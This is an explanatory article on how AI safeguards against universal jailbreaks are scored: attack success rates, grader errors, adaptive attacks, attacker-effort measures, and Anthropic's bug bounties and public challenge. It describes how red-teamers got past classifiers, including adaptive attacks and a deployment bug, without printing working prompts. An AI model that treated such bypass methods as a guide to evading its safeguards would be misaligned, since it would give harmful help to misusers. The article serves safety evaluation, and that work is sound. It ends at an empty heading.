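# Attacker effort and red-team hours as a measure of defences against universal jailbreaks

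## Universal jailbreaks and how safeguards are scored

A universal jailbreak is a reusable method of getting an AI model to give detailed, harmful help that its developer has tried to block. It works on most requests in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons. Companies and governments pay testers to look for these methods before people with bad intentions find them. Some testers judge a model's defences by how much effort the search takes, in hours, skill or money. Others run a set of attacks and count how many succeed.

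Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn is dangerous. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Many developers also use classifiers, separate models that check the user's input or the main model's output and block whatever they flag as harmful. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets the harmful help despite these safeguards.

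Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The attackers may be the developer's own staff, government specialists, or outsiders in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for the weaknesses they report. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has one of the main government teams, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A pass-or-fail test would have failed all of those systems, so testers need a finer score.

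### One bad answer and a reusable method

A single vile or dangerous answer from a chatbot, of the kind widely shared in screenshots, is a real failure, but it rarely enables anyone to do much. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI distinguished such one-off outputs from a "recipe" that consistently draws out accurate harmful information throughout a project that takes many exchanges with the model.

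Suppose a developer wanted to stop its model from helping people build wooden dinghies, and someone with no carpentry experience wanted to build one. A jailbreak that only got the model to name a suitable timber would barely help them. They would still have to draw the hull, cut and bend the planks, choose a glue, seal the joints, fit the rudder and work out why a plank had split. A universal jailbreak would get them help with all of these tasks and with problems nobody could foresee, much as if they could consult a boatbuilder whenever they got stuck.

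*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built to protect its models. It defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and extracts highly detailed harmful information. Such a jailbreak in effect turns the model into a version without safeguards.

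The definition reflects what Sharma and colleagues chiefly worry about, which is the model giving non-experts uplift, or extra ability to cause harm. They set three conditions for uplift to be serious. First, the answers must be reliable, because a novice cannot check them. A first-time boatbuilder told to use the wrong glue discovers the mistake only once the boat is in the water. Second, the model must help with the vast majority of the separate requests that the project calls for, since one missing step can spoil the rest. Third, the answers must be correct and specific. For the boatbuilder, they would have to give the type of glue, the mixing ratio and the curing time, because "use a waterproof glue" is general knowledge.

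Coverage matters more as a project gets longer. If a method yields a detailed answer 60% of the time, and each of ten steps needs one, a person gets through all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). Sharma and colleagues used a similar model that also allows for partial answers to suggest that their safeguards could cut uplift by orders of magnitude for long processes. They took the 60% from the most successful participant in an Anthropic bug bounty, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak by the paper's standard. They call the model illustrative, and it should be given no more weight than that, because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and because a determined person can look up a missing step elsewhere.

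Each tester has had to choose its own threshold for "vast majority". OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required answers to all ten of its questions. It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that cleared all ten and $10,000 to a team that did so with several prompts, which gives some idea of how much OpenAI values reusability. OpenAI (2026) has since raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and made the scheme an ongoing private programme. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. A method that fails on a fifth of the requests can therefore be universal by FAR.AI's definition but at best a partial success by OpenAI's.

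### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. If a tester sends 200 attack prompts and 30 of them obtain the forbidden help, the rate is 15%. Some tests also measure a baseline without the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, compares a system's responses to plain harmful requests with its responses to altered versions of the same requests, to measure how much less safely the system responds under attack.

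A success rate depends on what the tester chooses to include in the calculation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons between success rates fail for this reason. The table shows how much these choices can change the rate. The pass-mark row uses results from Sharma and colleagues, and the other rows use figures from Chouldechova and colleagues.

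| What varies | Test | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of requests | A published set of 160 plain requests, with no attack added | 31% to 52% over the whole set, depending on the model | 80% to 94% in certain categories |
| Tries per request | The same 160 requests, put to the model Llama 2 7B Chat | 31% with one try | 83% if one success in 50 tries is enough |
| Pass mark | The best single report in Anthropic's bug bounty, on ten questions | At least 7 of 10, at half the unguarded model's detail | At most 5 of 10, at matching detail |
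| Grader's errors | Two hypothetical systems, each with a true rate of 50% | 46% | 60% |

The figures for certain categories are high because many of the "harmful" requests were not harmful. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be plainly acceptable in two.

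A weak set of prompts can also make a model look safe. Sharma and colleagues report that about 14% of a sample of their red-teamers' prompts succeeded against a Claude model with refusal training but no classifiers, compared with 86% of a second set that the researchers assembled. The 14% is poor evidence of strong refusal training, because only about 16% of the same sample succeeded against a model with no safeguards. The red-teamers had probably reworded many questions so heavily that the answers no longer contained what the graders were looking for. For the second set, the researchers kept only prompts that had worked on an unguarded model. They also set a lower pass mark, so the two results differ in scoring as well as in prompts.

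The effect of repeated tries is partly arithmetic. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A request that gets through 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from a paper examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, which reported 89% success for its new attack method and 31% for an older one. The new method could pick the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older method had only one. The table's jump from 31% to 83% may not come from repeated tries alone, because the two tests used different graders and the second also used a setting that makes a model's answers more varied.

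Grading errors distort the measured success rate even when everything else is equal. Let *p* be the true success rate, *c* the share of real successes that the grader catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*). In the table's last row, the grader is right 80% of the time on both systems but makes different mistakes on each. The published figures imply that it catches 76% of real successes and passes 16% of failures on one system, compared with 90% and 30% on the other. As a result, the measured rates of two equally safe systems differ by 14 percentage points.

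### Grading against an unguarded model

Early studies often counted an attack as a success if the reply did not open with a stock refusal, as Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. This test is easy to run, but a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. To judge how much a jailbreak obtained, a tester needs to know how good the answer could have been. Sharma and colleagues use an unguarded model's answers as the standard for comparison.

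1. They put each question to an unguarded model and collect five answers.
2. A language model lists the key points of each answer by topic, then merges the five lists into one marking scheme, or rubric.
3. They work out how many of the rubric's topics the unguarded model's own answers cover on average. The usual share is about two-thirds.
4. A language model counts the topics in the answer that the jailbreak obtained, and they compare this count with the unguarded average.

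Suppose a rubric has twelve topics and the unguarded model covers eight on average. In Anthropic's bug bounty, an answer passed if it covered half that average, or four topics. Later automated tests required only a quarter of the average, with a minimum of two topics, but a language model also had to confirm that the answer addressed the original question. An answer covering three topics would therefore fail in the bug bounty but could count as a success in the automated tests.

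Scoring answers by counting topics rewards length. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in the bug bounty mostly exploited the grading, partly through long answers that earned points by volume. They thought many of those answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

Other testers have tried to tighten the procedure. In FAR.AI's tests, an answer must comply with the request, stay on its subject and contain at least half of the rubric's harmful points. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human labels on 600 attempts and found that they agreed on 89.0%. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. If these misses are spread evenly across requests, a method that works on 90% of them will score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. FAR.AI's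 counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The choice of grader can instead inflate the measured success rate. Mu ran six automated graders on the same human-labelled answers. On a set of 330 replies that left out plain refusals, the best grader agreed with the human labels 95.2% of the time. The grader from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, agreed 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the replies it counted as jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels.

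Graders of this kind do not measure what a reader could do with the answer. AISI says its universal jailbreaks yield information almost as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. It also warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests may be a poor guide to risk, because the information may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it.

### Static and adaptive attacks

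An attack is static if the attacker fixes it in advance, and adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the target's behaviour. The distinction does not depend on the number of messages. Timm and colleagues treat a scripted follow-up message as static, because the tester sends the same words whatever the model has said. They also treat a prompt as static if a language model has rewritten it once without seeing the target's reply.

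Static tests take little effort to run, and other people can repeat them exactly, but a developer can prepare for known attacks without becoming safer against new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, choosing and tuning one for each defence. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. Against two of the simpler defences, static attacks from a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

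Those two defences, like several others in the study, guard against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static and the best adaptive attack on each of several defences, and reports a smaller gap. On one small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, which may partly explain why they found a wider gap.

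They made that assumption because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defence at all, and they set aside how hard it would be. In May 2025, AISI described how a developer could red-team its safeguards to estimate how much effort malicious actors would need to get around them. Davies measures this effort by the hours his team needs to attack a model, though he calls this a "pretty rough metric".

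Testers disagree about what to report. They can report how often known attacks work, fixing the requests, the number of tries and the pass mark so that others can repeat the test. Or they can report how much time, skill or money it takes to find one attack that works reliably. A model may stop nearly every attack on a published list, yet someone who invents a new one may get past its safeguards within a day.

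## The case for measuring attacker effort

Someone who wants dangerous help from a model tries a prompt, reads the reply and changes their approach until they succeed or lose patience, rather than stopping at the end of a fixed list of prompts. Supporters of effort measures think a test should estimate how much effort such a person would need to succeed.

### Known attacks make poor tests

Developers also read published attacks, and can train a model or a classifier on a well-known prompt. After that, testing the prompt mainly shows whether they have done so. Timm and colleagues drew most of their attack ideas from public papers, code and forums, but usually rewrote the attacks because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of popular ones. They believed the idea behind an attack stays useful longer than any particular wording.

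Nasr and colleagues tested a defence that adds a protective instruction to the model's input. Its designers had tuned the instruction against earlier attacks, but two adaptive attacks got past it 98% and 96% of the time. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a defence kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero but failed in roughly one episode in three when the attacker could learn from each refusal and the defence stayed the same.

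Testers can slow the ageing of their test prompts by keeping them secret or replacing them often. Effort figures age as well. Davies reports that his team at AISI broke one model in about ten minutes using a public attack it already knew, so the team didn't have to search for one. Once a working method circulates, the effort falls to the time it takes to copy it, so an effort figure holds only for the date of the test.

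### Retries and expected cost

An attacker may need only one success, and can usually try again after a failure. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its safeguards stop 99% of attempts, even though an attacker who keeps trying is likely to succeed. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries (1 − 0.99^300). A success takes 100 tries on average. At $0.05 a try, those 100 tries would cost $5, and all 300 would cost $15.

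The same calculation shows how many tries a tester needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that 299 tries without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 prompts, is large enough for that. But if the true failure rate were 0.1%, the model would still withstand all 520 prompts about 59% of the time, and an attacker paying $0.05 a try would spend $50 on average to get a success.

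A standard success rate doesn't measure attacker effort. As *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, an attack that works on the first query counts the same as one that uses the whole query budget. The paper proposes a modified rate in which a success counts for less the more queries it took.

Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do, prefers to report the cost itself. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* covers capability tests, in which a model tries to complete a hacking task, and does not deal with safeguards. It reports the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. The model succeeded less often on one task than on another, but each success was much cheaper. On the first task it succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On the second it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per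 run, or $965 per success.

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a task as practically solved once attackers can afford the expected cost of solving it, however low the success rate. It also argues that evaluators should report how much they spent on tasks the model never completed. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is probably hard, whereas one abandoned after $2 may not be. Likewise, a failed search for a jailbreak is stronger evidence that a defence works when more was spent on the search.

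The calculation is easy to apply to jailbreaks, but the attacker's situation may differ. Irregular considers attackers who can choose among many targets, retry freely and suffer little if they fail. It accepts that where a failed attempt alerts the defender or closes off the route, the chance of success in the first few tries matters more than the cost. Banning accounts after suspicious requests likewise makes retrying harder. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting red-teamers continue after an offence that would have got them banned, but adding to their recorded time the hours a real user would need to regain access.

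The arithmetic also holds only if every try at the same request has a 1% chance. A model that always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the other 99 also has a 1% success rate, but 300 tries at one of the 99 would all fail. Real models can fall between these extremes. When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of two Llama 2 models' answers, the share of single tries that succeeded stayed at around 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. An average success rate is therefore not enough to work out what an attacker would have to pay for a particular answer. The $5 also excludes the work of telling correct answers from wrong ones, which a novice may be unable to do.

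### Spreading the cost of a search

A universal jailbreak can justify a much longer search than a single answer could. Imagine the boatbuilder has 200 questions that the model would normally refuse. If they need half an hour to get past the safeguards for each one, the project will take 100 hours. If they instead spend 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak and a minute applying it to each question, they need a little over 43 hours. With only ten questions, the search would be a waste of time, since they could get all the answers separately in five hours. They can also give the jailbreak to other people, who then skip the 40-hour search.

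Clymer and colleagues propose a way of recording effort that would show this difference. Specialists in the relevant threat prepare a set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer tries to get them answered. For each person, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. Answers can earn partial credit, based on how they compare with the unguarded model's answers. The curve for someone who breaks the requests one by one would climb steadily. Someone looking for a universal jailbreak might get no requests answered for days, then nearly all of them within an hour. Both could finish with the same success rate despite their different curves.

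### Comparing success rates across studies

Chouldechova and colleagues also explain when two success rates can fairly be compared. They treat a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for a wider group of patients. Comparing a success rate based on the best of 392 tries with one based on a single try is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The two rates estimate different things, so a larger sample would make each more precise without making the comparison fairer.

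The paper sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two rates must estimate comparable probabilities, and each test must measure its own probability accurately. To meet the first condition, testers have to specify what counts as success, what kinds of request they are interested in, and what the attacker knows and can use. A test can still fail the second condition if its requests are harmless or its grader makes different mistakes on different systems. For example, earlier researchers found that their graders often mistook a safe type of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

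Readers often cannot tell whether a study meets the conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their released code. Correcting the figures afterwards is often impossible unless the original researchers kept very detailed records.

Even a clearly defined success rate may describe only one version of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends also reporting the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds. If three versions each succeed on a different 20 requests out of 100, each has a success rate of 20%, but an attacker who tries all three can get answers to 60.

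These criticisms weaken the case for relying on success rates, but they do not show that effort is a better measure. Chouldechova and colleagues call for better-defined success rates, not for measuring effort instead. Their objection also applies to hours. Ten hours by a specialist who knows how the safeguards work cannot be compared with ten hours by a beginner, just as two-year survival cannot be compared with three-year survival.

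One argument in Kaur's paper more directly supports measuring effort. A test is informative only if strong and weak safeguards tend to produce different results. If a red team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, its failure against a new system multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. A team that breaks 90% of both kinds learns nothing from a failure about whether the system is strong.

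AISI's team has broken every system it has tested, but the time this takes may still separate strong systems from weak ones. Davies describes one model that took ten minutes to break and another, released six months later, that took more than seven hours.

### What AISI asks developers to show

In February 2025, UK AISI published a set of principles for testing safeguards against misuse. The abstract of *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes them as a step-by-step plan, and a shorter summary, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, explains the five steps.

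1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve. It should preferably also say whom they are supposed to stop and what it is assuming.
2. It lists its safeguards. Some prevent a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. It collects evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks. Outsiders should either produce some of this evidence, perhaps through a bug bounty, or check the developer's own.
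4. It plans regular reassessments, since people will keep inventing new jailbreaks.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements, and ideally lets outsiders criticise its reasoning.

Effort matters in the first and third steps. A developer that promises to stop a lone amateur needs different evidence from one that promises to stop a well-funded group, and a red-teaming result is weak evidence unless the testers had time and ability at least comparable to those of the attackers in question. But the summary does not specify a unit of effort or a minimum number of hours, and it allows static tests as one kind of evidence.

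*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, advises developers to compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the team falls short, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or an easier task. The draft also suggests recording who was on the team and how much time they had, which an outsider would need to know to interpret the result.

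Anthropic has a similar requirement for its more dangerous models. According to the text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), red-teaming must show that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to consistently obtain seriously dangerous help. Applying this requirement still involves deciding how many hours or dollars are realistic.

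In May 2025, UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addressed what developers should measure and where they should set their thresholds. It points to work by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom are at AISI, who propose feeding the estimated attacker effort into a model of risk. Other testers have not settled on this approach. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that companies report in a standard form how easily people can bypass them.

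### Different kinds of effort

A standard form would have to specify the kind of effort being measured. Testers use the word "effort" for several quantities, none of them a complete measure.

| Quantity | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours without a break | All the hours that testers spent on a system that nobody broke | How much longer a break would have taken |
| Time to first break | The hours one tester or team needed to find a universal jailbreak | How lucky or experienced the testers were |
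| Money | Wages, usage fees, equipment or the price of a ready-made jailbreak | Differences in what attackers pay, and changes in prices |
| Computation | The queries, text or processor time that an automated search used | The work of designing the search |
| Skill | The knowledge and experience an attacker needs | How long a skilled person would take |

Total hours are especially easy to misread. If 100 people each spend ten hours on a system and all fail, the total is 1,000 hours, but they may all have tried the same obvious ideas, so the result does not show that one person working for 1,000 hours would fail. The result is censored because the test ended before anyone broke the system, so it gives only a lower bound on the effort required.

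Which of two systems seems safer can also depend on the quantity used to compare them. Suppose the easiest way into system A takes a specialist six hours and $10 in usage fees. The easiest way into system B is a free program that a beginner can set up in an hour, but that then runs for two days and costs $2,000 in usage fees. A is six times as hard to break as B when measured by working hours, but B is 200 times as hard as A when measured by fees. Breaking A also takes more skill, while breaking B takes longer from start to finish.

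Even when all effort is converted into money, whether A or B is harder to break depends on the hourly rates assumed. If everyone's time is worth $100 an hour, A costs $610 to break and B costs $2,100. If the specialist charges $500 an hour, A costs $3,010 to break, which is more than B.

The kind of effort that matters most depends on whom the developer wants to stop. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A determined person with that budget could afford the fees for attacking system B, but might not get past system A, which takes a specialist to break. Nasr and colleagues consider a well-resourced attacker, and say that a defence lacks the kind of security good encryption provides if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. A safeguard could fail that standard and still stop most novices, at least until somebody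 publishes a way past it.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting the resources an attack used separately from how far the model complied and how severe the harm could be, because a combined score hides what each contributes. The example of systems A and B suggests that hours, fees and skill should also be reported separately from one another.

### The objection that effort has no natural unit

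Critics can fairly object that effort has no natural unit. Two laboratories can agree on what 15% of 200 prompts means, but an hour of one tester's work is not equivalent to an hour of another's, and hours, dollars and skill can't be converted into each other at a fixed rate.

One way to avoid the problem is to report a ratio. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget spent on each request by the success rate to get the budget per successful jailbreak, then compares this figure with and without the defence. For example, if an attacker spends an average of 30 queries on each request and succeeds with 10% of requests, each success takes 300 queries. If the attacker spends only three queries per request without the defence and succeeds with 60% of requests, each success takes five. The defence therefore multiplies the effort per success by 60, a ratio that doesn't depend on the unit of effort.

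The ratio still depends on the choice of unit. If the queries needed to beat the defence are ten times as long, and the provider charges by length, the same defence multiplies the cost in dollars by roughly 600. The ratio is also undefined if the attacker never succeeds. It is of little use for measuring the effort behind a universal jailbreak, because it averages over separate requests and the attacker does most of the work for a universal jailbreak once.

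Supporters of measuring effort can instead accept that the measure is crude and argue that it may still be more useful than a precise success rate. The hours an attacker would need help show whether they would give up before getting dangerous help, even if nobody can count those hours precisely. A precise success rate for last year's prompts may not answer that question. The effort needed for Davies's two models also differed by a factor of about 40, which is too much to blame on careless timekeeping, though some of the gap reflects his team's luck in already having an attack that worked on the first model.

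This reply assumes that the hours testers need are the right quantity to measure, which critics largely dispute. If one model takes professionals longer to jailbreak than another, it may not take longer for the people its developer is worried about. Those people might give up on both models within an afternoon, or buy an existing jailbreak. The measure may also be too imprecise to be useful. If the hours needed by two equally qualified teams can differ tenfold on the same model, a threefold difference between two models is very weak evidence that one is harder to jailbreak. A success rate may still be a suitable measure, since testers can let attackers adapt, give them all the same budget and count how often they succeed.

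## Counting hours in bug-bounty programmes

Anthropic's bug bounties provide some of the best-documented counts of red-team hours. A headline such as "3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" depends on how the company chose its testers, what it accepted as a jailbreak, and how it estimated the hours, since nobody supervised or timed the testers.

### Anthropic's first programme

Sharma and colleagues ran their programme with HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. They tested an early set of classifiers guarding Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 800 people applied. Another Claude model scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and 405 applicants then received invitations. Most of those invited had tried to jailbreak language models before, and some were full-time bug-bounty hunters.

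Sharma and colleagues count 183 people, fewer than half of the total, as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The second condition screens out people who used their free access for ordinary work. It could also screen out a tester so skilled that the classifiers rarely blocked them, but the results give no sign that such a tester took part.

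Participants had to find one method that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, paying more when more questions were answered. An answer passed if it got at least half the average score of an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic also gave participants help that a real attacker would lack. It described the system's design and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

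Participants sent in 113 reports over two months. Sharma and colleagues analysed 85 after removing those that were inapplicable, attacked the wrong subject or had been replaced by a newer version. No report had answers to all ten questions, although nine had answers to at least seven. The researchers also pooled each person's reports, since an attacker can use different methods for different questions, but nobody got more than six answers that matched the unguarded model's detail. Anthropic paid a total of $95,000 for the partial successes.

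The ten questions varied widely in difficulty. More than 30 reports answered the easiest one, while only four answered the hardest. Because a universal jailbreak had to work on all ten, a method could fail on the strength of one difficult question. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would really need answered, which matters more when a single question can decide the result.

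The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Refusing so many requests makes a model harder to jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues say that they put robustness first and that the refusal rate made the system impractical. Their hours are therefore evidence that classifiers can resist a large group of attackers when the developer tolerates a very high refusal rate, but much weaker evidence about a product that people would pay for.

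One report did at first look like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let a short stretch of text reach the user after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues blamed the way they had deployed the classifiers and did not count the report as a break. That makes sense for a test of classifiers, but an attacker would not care which part of the system had failed. As a test of the whole system, the programme arguably produced one universal jailbreak.

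### Turning activity logs into hours

Anthropic's logs recorded when each query arrived, but not how long people spent reading answers or thinking about what to try next, so Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours.

1. They divided the programme into time buckets of equal length.
2. They treated a person as working for the whole of any bucket in which that person sent at least one query.
3. They multiplied the number of active buckets by the length of a bucket to get each person's hours.
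4. They chose the length using a survey that 69 participants had answered partway through. The best length was the one that brought the total from these people's logs closest to the total hours they reported.
5. They applied that length to everybody's logs.

The bucket length greatly affects the number of hours counted. Suppose a tester sends queries at 10:02, 10:09 and 10:50. The queries fall into two buckets whether the buckets last 15 or 30 minutes, but the tester gets credit for half an hour with 15-minute buckets and an hour with 30-minute buckets.

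The researchers used a bootstrap to check how much the estimated total depended on who had replied to the survey. They drew 100,000 samples from the respondents, with some people appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all. They then fitted the bucket length to each sample and looked at how much the estimated total varied.

They then checked whether that variation was a fair guide to the error. In each of 1,000 trials, they fitted the method to 45 respondents and used it to predict the total hours of the other 24. The ordinary bootstrap range was much too narrow. To capture the reported total in 90% of trials, they had to widen it to run from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the bootstrap estimates, which would normally be a 99.9% confidence interval.

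The final estimate has a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's conservative figure of over 3,000 hours reflects the lower end of that interval. Some participants may have used scripts, which would cause automatic queries to be counted as human work, but excluding queries that arrived implausibly fast changed the mean by less than 150 hours. If the 183 active participants did nearly all the work, they spent about 26 hours each on average.

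The survey is the weakest part of the estimate. People tend to misremember how long they worked, and may count breaks or time when they were only half thinking about the problem. Anthropic paid $50 for each response and told participants that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. That removed one reason to exaggerate, but someone hoping for a bounty might still want to look hard-working.

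Any exaggeration in the self-reported hours inflates the total by the same proportion, because the researchers chose the bucket length to match those reports. If respondents overstated their hours by a quarter, the correct mean would be about 3,800 hours and the lower end of the interval about 2,600. The interval does not account for this error, since the "true" hours in the 1,000 trials were also self-reported. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overestimate the effort.

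### What zero finds can show

A long search that finds no universal jailbreaks limits how easy they can be to find, assuming that the chance of finding one in an hour of testing stays constant and is the same for every tester. If testers find *r* universal jailbreaks per hour on average, the chance of finding none in *H* hours is *e*^(−*rH*).

With *H* at 3,242 hours, this chance falls to 5% when *r* is about one find per 1,080 hours. A higher rate would have produced at least one find more than 95% of the time, so the programme's result rules it out with 95% confidence. With the mean of 4,720 hours, the limit is one find per 1,580 hours. Kaur's calculation uses the same reasoning, with tries instead of hours.

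The programme's result implies a rate of at most one find per 1,080 hours, but a small online community could probably break a system at that limit. At that rate, an attacker who spent 100 hours would have a 9% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If 20 attackers each spent 100 hours, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of them found one, and that person could share it with the rest.

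The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, because people learn. A tester may need a week to understand how the classifiers behave before any of their ideas has a real chance. Suppose a universal jailbreak always takes one person at least 40 hours. If 183 people each stopped after 18 hours, which gives roughly the lower estimate of 3,242 hours, none of them would find one, even if all of them would have succeeded in the forty-first hour. The rate could also fall over time as testers use up their best ideas and start repeating themselves, in which case later hours add less evidence than earlier ones.

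The assumption that hours are interchangeable is no safer. Participants ranged from newcomers to professionals, and if only a tenth of the hours came from people with a realistic chance of success, the relevant total is 324 hours. The limit then loosens to one find per 108 hours, which one person could work in three weeks full-time.

The result is zero only at the pass mark Anthropic chose. If seven answers out of ten had been enough, the programme would have had nine finds, or about one per 520 hours using the mean estimate. Sharma and colleagues thought the best reports mostly exploited the grading, so nine is probably too many. Still, the same hours of testing could produce a result of no breaks or about one a week, depending on a threshold that has little to do with the testers.

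### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic ran a second test from 3 to 10 February 2025, when it let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people took part, had more than 300,000 chats with the model and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count may leave out anyone who didn't pass it.

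Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two. Anthropic judged that only one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It classed another entry as borderline because the method needed substantial changes for some questions and the attacker had to supply parts of one answer. The other two entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic offered no money until the third day, when it announced prizes of $10,000 for the first entrant to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

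The timing of the four successes fits poorly with the assumption of a constant rate. If each had been equally likely to come at any time during the week, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would be (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Even if participants had spent half of their hours in those two days, the chance would be only about 6%. The successes probably came late because participants built on what they had learned and worked through the levels in order. The prizes may also have attracted stronger participants or persuaded existing ones to keep going.

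The number of finds again depends on the definition. The 3,700 hours produced one universal jailbreak, but four people passed every level, so counting each of them as a find makes the rate four times higher. The higher rate may be more relevant to someone who wants answers to eight particular questions, because all four people got them.

The two tests' results are compatible when measured in hours, even though the first set of classifiers survived two months of attacks and the second fell within a week. If both systems were equally hard to break, and the two programmes together produced one universal jailbreak, it would turn up in the public challenge about 44% of the time, since the challenge accounted for about 44% of the combined hours. The results therefore give no good reason to think that the second system was weaker, although it may have been. Anthropic's page gives a much lower refusal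 rate for an updated version of the classifiers, but not whether participants attacked that version.

Two features of the public challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which Anthropic points out a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the answer's instructions, a far slower process. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

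The grader made few mistakes that mattered. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on one question, but most people ran it again. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two people who had reached the last level without passing it, so grading errors probably did not change the number of winners.

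These results are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* refers to a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers in which participants found one universal jailbreak. That description matches the public challenge, not the invitation-only programme, which produced none.

### Counting finds per query

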